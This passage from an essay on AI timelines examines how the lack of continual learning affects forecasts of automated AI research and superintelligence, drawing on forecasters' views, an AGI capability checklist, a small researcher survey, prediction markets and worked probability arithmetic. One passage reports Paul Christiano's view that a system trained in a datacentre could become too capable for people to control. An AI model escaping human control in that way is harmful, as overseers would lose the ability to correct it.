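A comment on the essay restated Kokotajlo's answer but assumed a longer wait, suggesting that AI might compress the final 5 to 15 years of work on continual learning into one to three. It also repeated the argument that AI copies can pool their experience, but allowed for exceptions such as winning a war, because a thousand copies can't each be sent to a different war.

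### How the learning might get into the weights

In 2026 Patel became more specific about how AI might learn on the job. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he considers whether a model could simply keep six months of work in its input. His main objection is the memory this would take. In Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, each input token takes 320 kilobytes of working memory. If an analyst's work came to 30,000 tokens a day, six months of it would fill about 1.2 terabytes, more than eight times as much as the model's weights. Newer designs need less memory, but Patel also thinks people learn better because they keep the main lessons and forget most of the detail.

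Changing the weights through ordinary training requires far more examples than one job provides. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests edits to code, learns continually by predicting which edits users will accept. It can do this because it handles more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same objective. One analyst's corrections would provide far too few examples. Patel therefore regards sample efficiency and continual learning as closely connected.

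He describes one possible solution, called on-policy self-distillation. After a long session, the model with the whole session in its input serves as the teacher, and the same model without that input is the student. The student attempts a task, and training adjusts its weights to bring its prediction for each token closer to the teacher's. Nobody has to score the result, and the student gets a signal at every token instead of one reward at the end. If the student makes an early mistake, the rest of its attempt is of little use for training, but the teacher can rewrite the attempt from that point.

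Patel also suggests that a model could build simulations of its work and practise in them. He calls this dreaming. Unlike Anthropic's feature of the same name, it would change the model's weights. EfficientZero, a game-playing system, plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one, so it would probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after each had played for two hours. A workplace is much harder to simulate, and Patel considers the idea speculative.

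Patel imagined that by the end of 2027 an AI might work beside someone for a week, get a thumbs up or down, and, if the week went well, absorb what it learned into its weights. This possibility doesn't replace his 2032 date for AI that learns as well as a person. But it shows that he had come to see several plausible routes to continual learning, whereas in June 2025 he had seen no obvious one.

### Greenblatt's dates

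Greenblatt lengthened his own timeline in 2025 and then shortened it in 2026. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), he cut his probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He had thought 2025 might bring a sudden jump in AI's ability to do long tasks, but it hadn't by then.

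If METR's time horizon doubled every 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years. Greenblatt's median estimate for fully automating research engineering was about two years after that, and automating the rest of AI research would take perhaps another 3 to 18 months. Together, these estimates put the full automation of AI research between late 2031 and early 2033.

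The two-year step leaves some room for whatever benchmarks miss, though Greenblatt didn't say how much of it was for learning on the job. Greenblatt also thought that people need different skills for a project of several months than for a task of a day or a week, but no further skills for projects lasting years. If so, an AI that could handle a few months' work might soon manage much longer projects.

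In April 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have even odds of completing some software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided the tasks were easy to check and needed few new ideas. Many such projects can be split among workers who know little about the whole, so success at them is weak evidence that AI can do jobs that take months to learn.

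That spring Greenblatt also compared forecasts with Lifland's, and put the Automated Coder (AC) somewhat earlier and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) somewhat later. These differences would fit the view that coding doesn't require much learning on the job but some other occupations do, though Greenblatt didn't give that as the reason. Greenblatt also warned that the numbers weren't very stable.

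By August, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt's median forecasts were around 2030 or 2031 for automating AI research and around 2033 for AI that beats people at any job. Although these medians are two or three years apart, he expected the second milestone would probably follow within a year of the first.

The two-year difference between the medians doesn't contradict this. For example, if AI research is equally likely to be automated at any time from 2027 to 2035, the median is 2031. If superiority at every job then follows one year later with 80% probability and ten years later with 20%, the median for that milestone is 2033, although the typical delay is one year. A forecaster can expect research to solve continual learning quickly and still put the second median two years after the first, because of a modest chance that it won't.

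### What changed Patel's mind

In that August conversation, Greenblatt argued that automated research could produce four or five years of normal progress in one year. Patel, who had long been sceptical, asked why researchers had taken so long to build reasoning models if intelligence was what they lacked, and whether the easy discoveries would be gone by 2030. He also pointed out that AI had proved mathematical results but hadn't invented anything like group theory, and suggested that AI research might need ideas of that kind.

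Greenblatt answered that machine learning is a much shallower subject than mathematics. Its important ideas are easy to explain, improvements usually add up, and researchers can see when they are halfway to a goal. AI could therefore practise on small experiments, such as training a model the size of GPT-2 on eight chips. Patel suggested giving an AI the task of training, by any method, a model that keeps improving as it replays the same video game. This would be direct practice at research on continual learning. Patel came away thinking that Greenblatt had made a pretty good case.

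Three months later, Patel announced that he expected superintelligence by 2030, and possibly in 2027. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put it most of a decade away. He attributes the change to debates on and off his podcast, evidence such as METR's report on Anthropic, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Anthropic had also reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

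The main case builds on Greenblatt's argument. Mathematicians value a new theory more than the answer to most individual questions, while AI companies mainly want methods that work, so AI's weakness at asking deep questions should matter less in AI research than in mathematics.

None of this evidence shows that AI can learn on the job. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he repeats that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He expects AI that is narrowly good at machine-learning research to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. By the end of that year, AI would be capable in the general way that people are.

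Patel still thinks AI needs continual learning to do general work, and he doesn't think current models are close to having it. He no longer thinks AI needs it to do AI research, and he expects that research to produce it for everything else. He called this plan super implausible in December 2025. The research could still fail to produce a better learner, which would push back his date for superintelligence.

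Mowshowitz welcomed such changes of mind but thought many of them should have come months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster progress.

### Whether a machine can score progress in learning

Patel's new forecast depends on whether AI researchers can measure progress towards better learning. Cindy Wu objected on X that much of the difficulty in building human-level AI is turning vague goals into measures that a model can't game. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether an AI trained only on material from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He expects a method that does well on such tests to be useful elsewhere, just as the transformer, which researchers invented for translation, now underlies most language models.

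He also answered his earlier worry that progress depends on data from human experts. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data had improved pretraining more than better designs had. But the data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text, work that AI could take over.

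The video-game test is a good test of quick learning, but Patel's own essay on learning on the job gives a reason not to rely on it too much. He argued that AI improves fastest where it can repeat the same task thousands of times in an identical simulation, which isn't possible for building a business or winning an election. An AI could run thousands of experiments on learning games in a week, but checking that a new method still works after six months on the job would be much slower. That check might take only one or two attempts if methods that succeed at games also work in offices. Otherwise, the loop would be much slower than Patel expects.

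Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI on human feedback and now heads the Alignment Research Center, is open to much earlier dates. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast episode published three days after Patel's change of forecast, Christiano gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He argues that a system trained entirely inside a datacentre could still be too capable for people to compete with or control. He and Patel also discuss why superintelligence would be good at learning from real-world experience. On that view, AI doesn't need to have worked in an office before it becomes superintelligent, because it can learn the job afterwards. This is closest to "arrives on the way". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, notes that Christiano might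 have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing.

Other well-informed people still expect a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), from late November, Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil gives about 20%, and his median for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam. If it can do so within a few hours on games it has never seen, it will have passed one of Patel's tests of learning, though whether it can edit his videos will still need to be tested.

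## Capability checklists, surveys and markets

Some forecasters list the mental abilities people have, identify which ones AI lacks, and estimate how long each will take to build. Continual learning is one item on such lists. On the best-known list, from October 2025, GPT-5 scored 57% overall but zero for storing new memories. One co-author gave even odds that a model would score above 95% by the end of 2028. A survey of AI safety researchers and a play-money prediction market also provide estimates for continual learning. These estimates differ widely, partly because some people would count an AI that keeps good notes, while others would accept only one that masters a job.

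### Ten abilities, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and level of its mental abilities. They score AI on ten broad abilities adapted from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI.

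| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to continually learn new information, accounts for 10 of the 43 points that GPT-5 lost. In some of the tests, the AI has to recall a phone number, a set of words or details of a 3,000-word story after 48 hours' worth of other experience. Others check whether, after a week's worth, it still follows an instruction to use the Oxford comma or can still carry out a procedure for cleaning data. One sample request, which a new analyst could handle, is to format a balance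 sheet to a standard that the user explained earlier that week.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 were almost certain to score zero. The tester has to open a new session, so that the AI can't reread the original material, and turn off external tools such as internet search. A model with frozen weights then retains nothing from the earlier session.

The rules don't specify whether a memory file counts as an external tool. Models now keep much better notes, and a phone number or a preference for the Oxford comma fits easily in a note, so the newest models could probably score several points higher if testers allowed such files. But Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a "capability contortion", in which an AI uses a strength to cover for a weakness. They apply the term to searching stored documents and to very long inputs, which they consider computationally demanding and inadequate for work that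 builds up over days or weeks. They suggest instead a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights.

Even full marks for memory storage wouldn't show that an AI can learn a job. Eight of the ten points are for recalling facts, stories, sounds and images, and only two are for following new rules and procedures. An AI could earn all ten without being able to learn which of a client's figures look wrong, because none of the tests measures what it learns from six months of work on the same accounts.

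### Totals that hide a zero

A model with a zero for memory storage and perfect scores elsewhere would get 90 points, which looks close to AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system should be called generally intelligent, and objects to scoring that lets fast processing make up for having no lasting memory.

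*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies a stricter average, the geometric mean, to the same results. The geometric mean of n scores is the nth root of their product. For example, GPT-5 scored 100%, 0%, 25% and 50% on the four parts of working memory. The ordinary average of these scores is 43.8%, but the geometric mean is 1.9%, which is above zero only because the calculation replaces the zero with a tiny number.

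The table below applies both averages to an imaginary model with full marks for the other nine abilities.

| Memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% |
| 10% | 91% | 79% |
| 50% | 95% | 93% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

With the geometric mean, the forecast date would depend mostly on when the memory storage score rose above zero. Passing a single one-point test, such as repeating phone numbers and short quotations, would raise this model's overall score from 0% to 79%. The geometric mean would therefore exaggerate the progress about as badly as the ordinary average hides the gap in memory storage.

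### The dates in the companion essay

Khoja and Hiscott (2025) use the list to make a forecast in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. They ask whether each missing ability needs only ordinary research and engineering, a breakthrough on the scale of OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024, or a shift as large as the arrival of pretrained transformers. Adam Khoja also co-wrote the definition.

Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research to close nearly all the capability gaps. Scores on MindCube, a test of spatial memory, had risen from 38.8% for GPT-4o to 59.7% for GPT-5. Anthropic's models already made up facts much less often than OpenAI's, which suggested that fabrication was solvable too. The exception is continual learning, which Khoja and Hiscott think needs a breakthrough, though probably not a new paradigm. They call it the most uncertain of the gaps.

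Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Such a score requires some continual learning, as the list measures it, because memory storage accounts for ten of the 100 points. Even with full marks elsewhere, a model needs more than five of those ten points to pass 95%.

A straight-line extrapolation gives almost the same date as Khoja's forecast, though Khoja doesn't present the forecast as an extrapolation. The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and at that pace it would reach 95 in about September 2028. But none of the 30 points came from memory storage. Without gains there, the total can't rise above 90, which it would reach in spring 2028 at the same pace. Going higher depends on a breakthrough whose date can't be estimated from past scores.

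Khoja and Hiscott argue that the breakthrough may be near because leading companies were working on it and had ideas, such as updating the weights during a session, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested. Their comparison with reasoning models helps estimate how big the advance would be, but not when it will come. That same month Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, also listed continual learning among the abilities AI agents lacked, and thought it would take about a decade to solve them all. In a note on a later cross-post of his and Hiscott's essay, Khoja writes that newer models have made him more confident in the same dates.

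### Scoring the models of 2026

In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of the most impressive progress since GPT-5 would barely raise the total score. For example, GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, so solving a Millennium Prize problem would add nothing.

In September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra, but there was no agreed score to check his claim against. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI who helped write the 2025 definition, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. Marcus then turned to a different list of ten requirements, taken from a bet, several of which Forrester considers closer to superintelligence. If GPT-6 Astra still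 scores zero for memory storage, it can get at most 90 points, so Huang was wrong by the 2025 definition, however well the model does at everything else.

### The UK's eight indicators

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has its own checklist but doesn't calculate an overall score. *Understanding AI Trajectories*, by Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues, uses eight indicators of progress towards AI that could automate most cognitive work to assess the state of AI as of September 2025. It draws on published research, expert interviews and an internal workshop. One of the eight indicators is continual learning after deployment.

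UK AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews, reports that some of the experts thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning. Experts in general may be more likely to hold this view, because the institute mostly interviewed people who expect larger language models to be enough for AGI. The summary gives no date for continual learning or AGI.

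The institute found that current systems arguably had no natural way to keep learning on their own after release. It recommends watching whether models that adapt their own weights move from laboratory demonstrations into real use. By late 2026 this had only partly happened, because engineers run the updates to Cursor's model and Fan's self-editing model is still an experiment.

Progress on long tasks was much faster. UK AISI projected, using a seven-month doubling time, that AI would complete month-long software tasks by 2030, whereas METR's newer trend implies mid-2027. Forecasters therefore can't assume that continual learning is advancing as quickly as the time horizon. Sarma and colleagues recommend using such indicators to organise regular assessments, and warn against using them to trigger responses automatically. That advice suits continual learning, which will probably arrive gradually.

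### What nine researchers expected

In 2026 the AI safety researchers who proposed the three-part definition of continual learning surveyed other people in the field. Ten replied, and one asked to keep their answers private. The other nine included staff from METR and Redwood Research, two doctoral students and four anonymous respondents. One of the nine was Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timelines forecast for AI 2027. Every question was optional, and the organisers called the survey fairly low-effort.

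Five of the seven who answered gave less than a 50% chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years, and three gave less than 30%. But four of six gave more than a 50% chance that the first transformative AIs would be continual learners, and three of those four gave more than 70%. The survey defined transformative AI as AI that could do the tasks behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or behind more than half of all wages.

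Someone can hold both views by expecting transformative AI to take longer than three years. Suppose that in any year there is a 15% chance that continual-learning agents become widespread, if they haven't already. The chance that this happens within n years is

1 − 0.85ⁿ

That is 39% for three years and 80% for ten, so a person who expects transformative AI in ten years could give both answers. The first transformative AI could also be a single system inside one company, built long before such agents are common. One respondent who gave 40% for widespread agents would have given about 65% for working prototypes held back from wide use by problems such as cost, reliability or security.

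Neither answer implies that transformative AI requires continual learning. A respondent might think that continual learning is easier and will come first, or that automated research will produce it on the way to transformative AI.

The numbers are too small to show what the field believes. Even if the seven were a random sample, five out of seven would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 29% to 96% of AI safety researchers. People skipped different questions, so it is possible that none of the nine gave both answers.

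The survey is better evidence of how much people disagree. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. One respondent expected continual-learning agents to take 10 to 15 years, and another thought the definition was too loose to base a prediction on. In two comments, respondents objected that the definition seemed to require changes to the weights, which would exclude a model that writes skill files for itself.

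### A market that doesn't require lasting memory

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on future events, and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of its probability. In 2025, with twelve people trading, *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* had a price of 39%. (An LLM is a large language model.)

The market resolves to yes only if a breakthrough meets four conditions. It must make models better at learning from context while in use, for example by handling long inputs better or learning more from mistakes during a task. It must be a major new idea and not just the result of more scaling. It must apply to general language models, not to one narrow problem. It must also be widely accepted and already in publicly available models, so a promising paper like the one on Titans isn't enough.

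None of these conditions requires the learning to last, so a new way of handling very long inputs could resolve the market to yes even if the model forgot everything at the end of each session. Cursor's model would probably not qualify because it is only for coding. Anthropic's offline review of notes is more likely to qualify, since it works with general models and helps them learn from their mistakes. Whoever settles the market would still have to decide whether it is a conceptual breakthrough or just good engineering.

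A price set by twelve people betting play money is weak evidence, and this one also partly reflects guesses about how strictly someone will apply the conditions.

### What counts as arrival

Some observers thought in early 2026 that ordinary notes and files already made up for much of the lack of continual learning. The policy writer Dean Ball wrote in February that new coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic had made him think the problem was more tractable. When he gave Claude Opus 4.6 a complex project, it would search earlier projects on his computer for useful lessons. It might find that a dataset had once needed an unusual preparation step before it worked with a particular tool. An engineer might learn such things over weeks or months, and Ball thought models could do the same without a breakthrough. However, this worked only because the earlier projects had left files for the model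 to read.

Mowshowitz predicted the same month that skill files and context would mostly solve continual learning, and that this would be clear within the year. He also objected to putting lessons into the weights, because companies release a better model every few months and a customer would have to repeat the training each time or stay one model behind. With notes, the customer can carry them over to the new model. Ball and Mowshowitz's position fits the "worked around" category, although they regard the workaround as a kind of continual learning.

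Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks people use "continual learning" to mean two different things. One is the ability to use an almost unlimited input without performing much worse, which he expected models to have in 2026 or 2027. The other is the ability to get good at a particular job after the first day. Nesov thinks this would take reinforcement learning aimed at the obscure things that one copy of the AI has to deal with, such as a single client's accounting codes.

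Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets an even higher standard. He told Transformer that an AI with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add what it learned without overwriting old memories. Google's HOPE, a research model with at most 1.3 billion parameters, forgot less than standard models, but its tests didn't cover learning new skills in real settings.

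| What counts as arrival | Whose standard | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Useful lessons from notes, skill files and old projects | Ball and Mowshowitz | Largely met for coding |
| A new idea that improves learning from context | The Manifold market | Debatable |
| Recall in a new session without external tools | Hendrycks and colleagues | Zero for GPT-5 in 2025, no newer official score |
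| Models that adapt their own weights in real use | UK AISI | Partly met |
| Mastery of a particular job | Nesov, and Patel in his forecast for 2032 | Not met |
| Unaided learning from any new experience | Liu | Not met |

Two people could therefore agree about every product on the market and still give dates six years or more apart.

Nesov also doubted that the early form of continual learning would bring AGI any closer between 2026 and 2028. He argued that pretraining gives a model broad but shallow ability, while reinforcement learning gives it deep ability only in skills that developers pick by hand. A model that adapts to its workplace at the shallow level could earn much more money and help pay for larger training runs without gaining deep ability in general. He made an exception for AI that could set up reinforcement learning for itself whenever it needed a new skill. Another commenter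 replied that continual learning would probably make time horizons much longer.

METR's findings at Anthropic have since weakened Nesov's argument as it applies to AI research, because they suggest that models relying on notes and long inputs can already speed up that research a great deal. If that research leads to the deeper kind of learning, the shallow kind will have brought AGI forward indirectly. Nesov's argument is stronger for jobs like the analyst's, where much of the knowledge is never written down.

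## How far the dates move

No leading forecaster appears to have published separate dates for a world where researchers solve continual learning and one where they don't, so any estimate of its effect depends on assumptions. In the comparison of coding, AI research and other work below, which starts from Patel's 2032 date, requiring continual learning delays a milestone by zero to four and a half years. The delay is longest if AI needs continual learning before it can take over coding.

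| Forecast | Milestone | Treatment of continual learning | Stated date | Shift attributed to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | Required | About 2050 | No figure |
| Davidson, 2023 | All cognitive tasks automated | Arrives on the way | About 2040 | No figure |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Human-level AI | Worked around | About 2027 | No figure |
| GATE, 2025 | Full automation | Not represented | 2034 | No figure |
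| AI 2027, 2025 | Superintelligence | Arrives on the way | December 2027 | No figure |
| Patel, June 2025 | Humanlike learning on the job | Required | 2032 | The whole date |
| Kokotajlo, June 2025 | Humanlike learning on the job | Arrives on the way | End of 2028 | AI research brings learning forward from 2032 |
| Khoja, October 2025 | Over 95% on the AGI checklist | Required | End of 2028 | No figure |
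| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Human-level AI | Required | No date | No figure |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder (AC) | Worked around | November 2027 | No figure |
| Lifland, August 2026 | AC | Not represented | January 2030 | No figure |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI research automated | Worked around | 2030 or 2031 | No figure |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI better than people at any job | Arrives on the way | About 2033 | No figure |
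| METR's trend, late 2026 | Year-long tasks, 50% success | Not represented | Autumn 2028 | No figure |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Not represented | Probably 2027 | No figure |
| Patel, November 2026 | Superintelligence | Arrives on the way | By 2030 | No figure |

The two filled-in entries in the last column are about when continual learning itself will arrive. Neither estimates how long its absence would delay anything else.

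*Perspectives on continual learning*, a survey of nine AI safety researchers, comes closest to a conditional forecast. Its organisers asked how likely the first transformative AIs were to be continual learners, but not when transformative AI would arrive in either case.

A second play-money market, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?*, is priced at 57%. It resolves to yes if, before January 2028, one of the top ten models on LMArena, a site that ranks models, has a public version that learns by updating its weights during use or between sessions. The price isn't tied to any date for advanced AI. It suggests that some form of learning in the weights will probably arrive about five years before Patel's 2032 date for humanlike learning, but a general model that retrained on its users' sessions every few hours, as Cursor's does, might meet the conditions.

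Sarma and colleagues recommend building forecasts around conditional questions, such as how the dates would change with different levels of investment. Forecasters could do the same for continual learning by estimating when SAR would arrive if no leading company has a model that learns on the job by the end of 2028.

### The later of two dates

Let E be the date when everything a milestone needs besides continual learning is ready, and C the date when continual learning is ready. The milestone arrives at the later of E and C if it requires continual learning, and at E if it doesn't.

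Suppose a forecaster gives E a 40% chance of being 2028, 35% of being 2030 and 25% of being 2036, and gives C a 40% chance of being 2030, 20% of being 2032 and 40% of being 2045. If the two dates are independent, the chance that both have arrived by a given year is the chance that E has arrived by then multiplied by the chance that C has.

| By the end of | Everything else ready | Continual learning ready | Both ready | Milestone reached, with a 50% chance that it needs both |
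|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 2030 | 75% | 40% | 30% | 52.5% |
| 2032 | 75% | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| 2036 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 2045 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The median date, meaning the first by which the probability reaches 50%, is 2032 for continual learning and 2030 for everything else the milestone requires. The median for having both is later, 2036, because a delay in either one delays the milestone.

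If the forecaster gives a 50% chance that the milestone requires continual learning, the average of the two possible medians, 2030 and 2036, is 2033. But the combined median is still 2030, because the chance of reaching the milestone by then is half of 75% plus half of 30%, or 52.5%. Uncertainty about continual learning moves the average date more than three years later but leaves the median unchanged.

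If the forecaster raises the chance that continual learning is required to 60%, the median jumps to 2032, and at 90% it jumps to 2036. A real forecast would cover every month instead of a few selected years, so its median would move more smoothly. Two forecasters could still agree on when each technology would be ready and see very different shifts, with the median hardly moving for one who mildly doubts that AI can do without continual learning and moving by years for one who strongly doubts it.

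E and C are probably not independent, because better researchers or more computing power would tend to bring both sooner. If the two dates moved together as closely as these probabilities allow, the median date for having both would be 2032 instead of 2036.

Other abilities may be missing too. Genewein and colleagues write that researchers are also trying to add working memory and good decision-making in interactive settings. If a milestone needed three such abilities, each with an independent 60% chance of being ready by 2032, the chance of having all three by then would be only 22%. A forecaster who adds a delay only for continual learning may therefore still be too optimistic.

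### When AI speeds up the search

The most important link between the two dates is that AI can help researchers find better ways to learn. If AI coders arrive at date A, with W years of ordinary research left to do on continual learning, and research then runs m times as fast, the new date is

C = A + W ÷ m

Patel originally forecast continual learning for mid-2032 at the ordinary pace of research. If AI coders arrive at the start of 2028, 4.5 years of research at that pace would remain. Research running five times as fast would finish in 0.9 years, near the end of November 2028. The AI Futures Project estimated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by autumn 2026. At that speed, the remaining research would take about 2.6 years and finish in August 2030.

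The first gains in speed save the most time. Going from the ordinary pace to 1.7 times that pace saves 22 months, and going from 1.7 to 5 times saves another 21. Going from 5 to 10 times saves only about five more.

The 1.7 figure is probably too low for a world with AI coders, because it describes AI that hasn't reached that level. But a fivefold acceleration is much more than anyone has measured, and faster coding alone may not produce it if researchers run short of computing power for experiments. The figure 1.7 can also refer to research labour rather than overall progress, as it did in a private estimate from Greenblatt that AI Futures Project cited in August 2026. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, 1.7 times as much labour makes progress only about 1.3 times as fast. Continual learning would then arrive in mid-2031.

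The formula also assumes that every part of the research speeds up. Halstead set a minimum of six months between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in a quarter of the simulations, to allow for unknown steps that have to happen one after another. The group had only recently added the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms, and suspected that it had missed similar delays. If one of the 4.5 years of research on continual learning consisted of trials in real jobs, which have to run at normal speed, a fivefold acceleration of everything else would give September 2029 instead of November 2028.

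The result depends most on the assumption that AI coders can arrive without continual learning. If they can't, the fivefold acceleration doesn't begin until continual learning is solved, and the date returns to mid-2032. If current AI is already helping, though, the delay would be shorter: research on continual learning that ran at 1.7 times the ordinary pace from November 2026 would finish around March 2030. The survey's organisers treat which comes first as an open question, and suggest studying which parts of AI research and continual learning AI can already automate and which have to wait for something else.

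People also disagree about W. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that the lack of continual learning was a major bottleneck. Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". If the ordinary date were mid-2042 instead of mid-2032, the extra ten years of work would add two years at a fivefold speed-up and nearly six at a 1.7-fold speed-up.

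### Coding, AI research and other work

The delay from requiring continual learning also depends on which milestone needs it first. Suppose everything except continual learning is ready for AI to take over coding in January 2028, AI research in January 2029 and all white-collar work in January 2030. At the ordinary pace of research, continual learning would again arrive in mid-2032. Research runs either 1.7 or 5 times as fast once AI takes over coding, and 5 times as fast in both cases once AI takes over AI research.

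| First milestone that needs continual learning | Date if it didn't need it | Date if AI coders speed research up 1.7 times | Date if they speed it up 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | January 2028 | Mid-2032 | Mid-2032 |
| AI research | January 2029 | August 2030 | January 2029 |
| All white-collar work | January 2030 | January 2030 | January 2030 |

Requiring continual learning at the coding stage adds four and a half years to the timeline, while requiring it at the research stage adds either 20 months or nothing. If only general white-collar work needs it, automated research produces continual learning before it is needed, by about July 2029 even in the slower case.

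By contrast, the chance that a milestone needs continual learning rises from low for coding to high for jobs like the analyst's. So continual learning is most likely to be needed for the milestones where AI has had the most time to help invent it. In the slower case, a 10% chance that coding needs it delays the average date for coding by about five months, and a 27% chance that AI research needs it delays the average date for AI research by about the same amount.

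The delay for white-collar work is zero only if continual learning is not too hard to solve. If solving it would take until mid-2042 at the ordinary pace, AI would master white-collar work in July 2031 in the slower case, 19 months late. Real-world trials could also cause a delay. An accounting firm might want to watch an AI handle its clients' accounts for a full year, and the firm could not finish that trial in a month. With a year of such trials, the original 4.5 years of work would end in May 2030, about four months late.

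The same arithmetic can be used to test a published forecast. In August 2026, a reader commenting on the forecast by Lifland and colleagues noted that Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. That puts it no later than about February 2029, at most 15 months after his median for AC. Research would have to run about 3.7 times as fast on average to complete, in those 15 months, the work that Patel expected to last until mid-2032. Notes and retraining might make some of that work unnecessary, but if TED-AI needs humanlike learning, a smaller speedup would mean a longer gap between AC and TED-AI.

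### How this compares with other disagreements

Several other disputed assumptions change the forecasts by about as much as a 20-month delay. A more cautious treatment of research automation added two years to Lifland's forecast in December 2025, though an exponential trend in task length would have added five years to Kokotajlo's. The delay of four and a half years in the coding case would be close to the largest of these effects.

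The August 2026 medians for AC from Lifland and colleagues differed by up to 26 months, even though they used the same model. Their forecasts differed much more at the late end. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of AC by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance by October 2070.

Doubts about continual learning would mostly affect that late end, but the forecasters didn't separate them from other doubts. The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of AC by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was overconfident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Halstead's stated reasons were broader than continual learning and included unknown problems of any kind, but even if continual learning accounted for the whole reduction, it would imply roughly a one-in-ten chance of an obstacle that lasts beyond 2034.

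Past changes of mind were often larger still. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was roughly 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by November of that year. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025, then to January 2035 by January 2026. Their recorded reasons included faster progress on benchmarks, errors in their own models and a slowdown in pretraining, but neither cited a change of view about continual learning.

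Sarma and colleagues report that rewording a survey question can also move AI researchers' forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same. On Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, the forecast date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others.

### What past accuracy can settle

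Forecasters' track records may help show whose view of continual learning to trust. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months.

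Some errors were very large. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, but OpenAI published an AI's solution to one in September 2026. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Even *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

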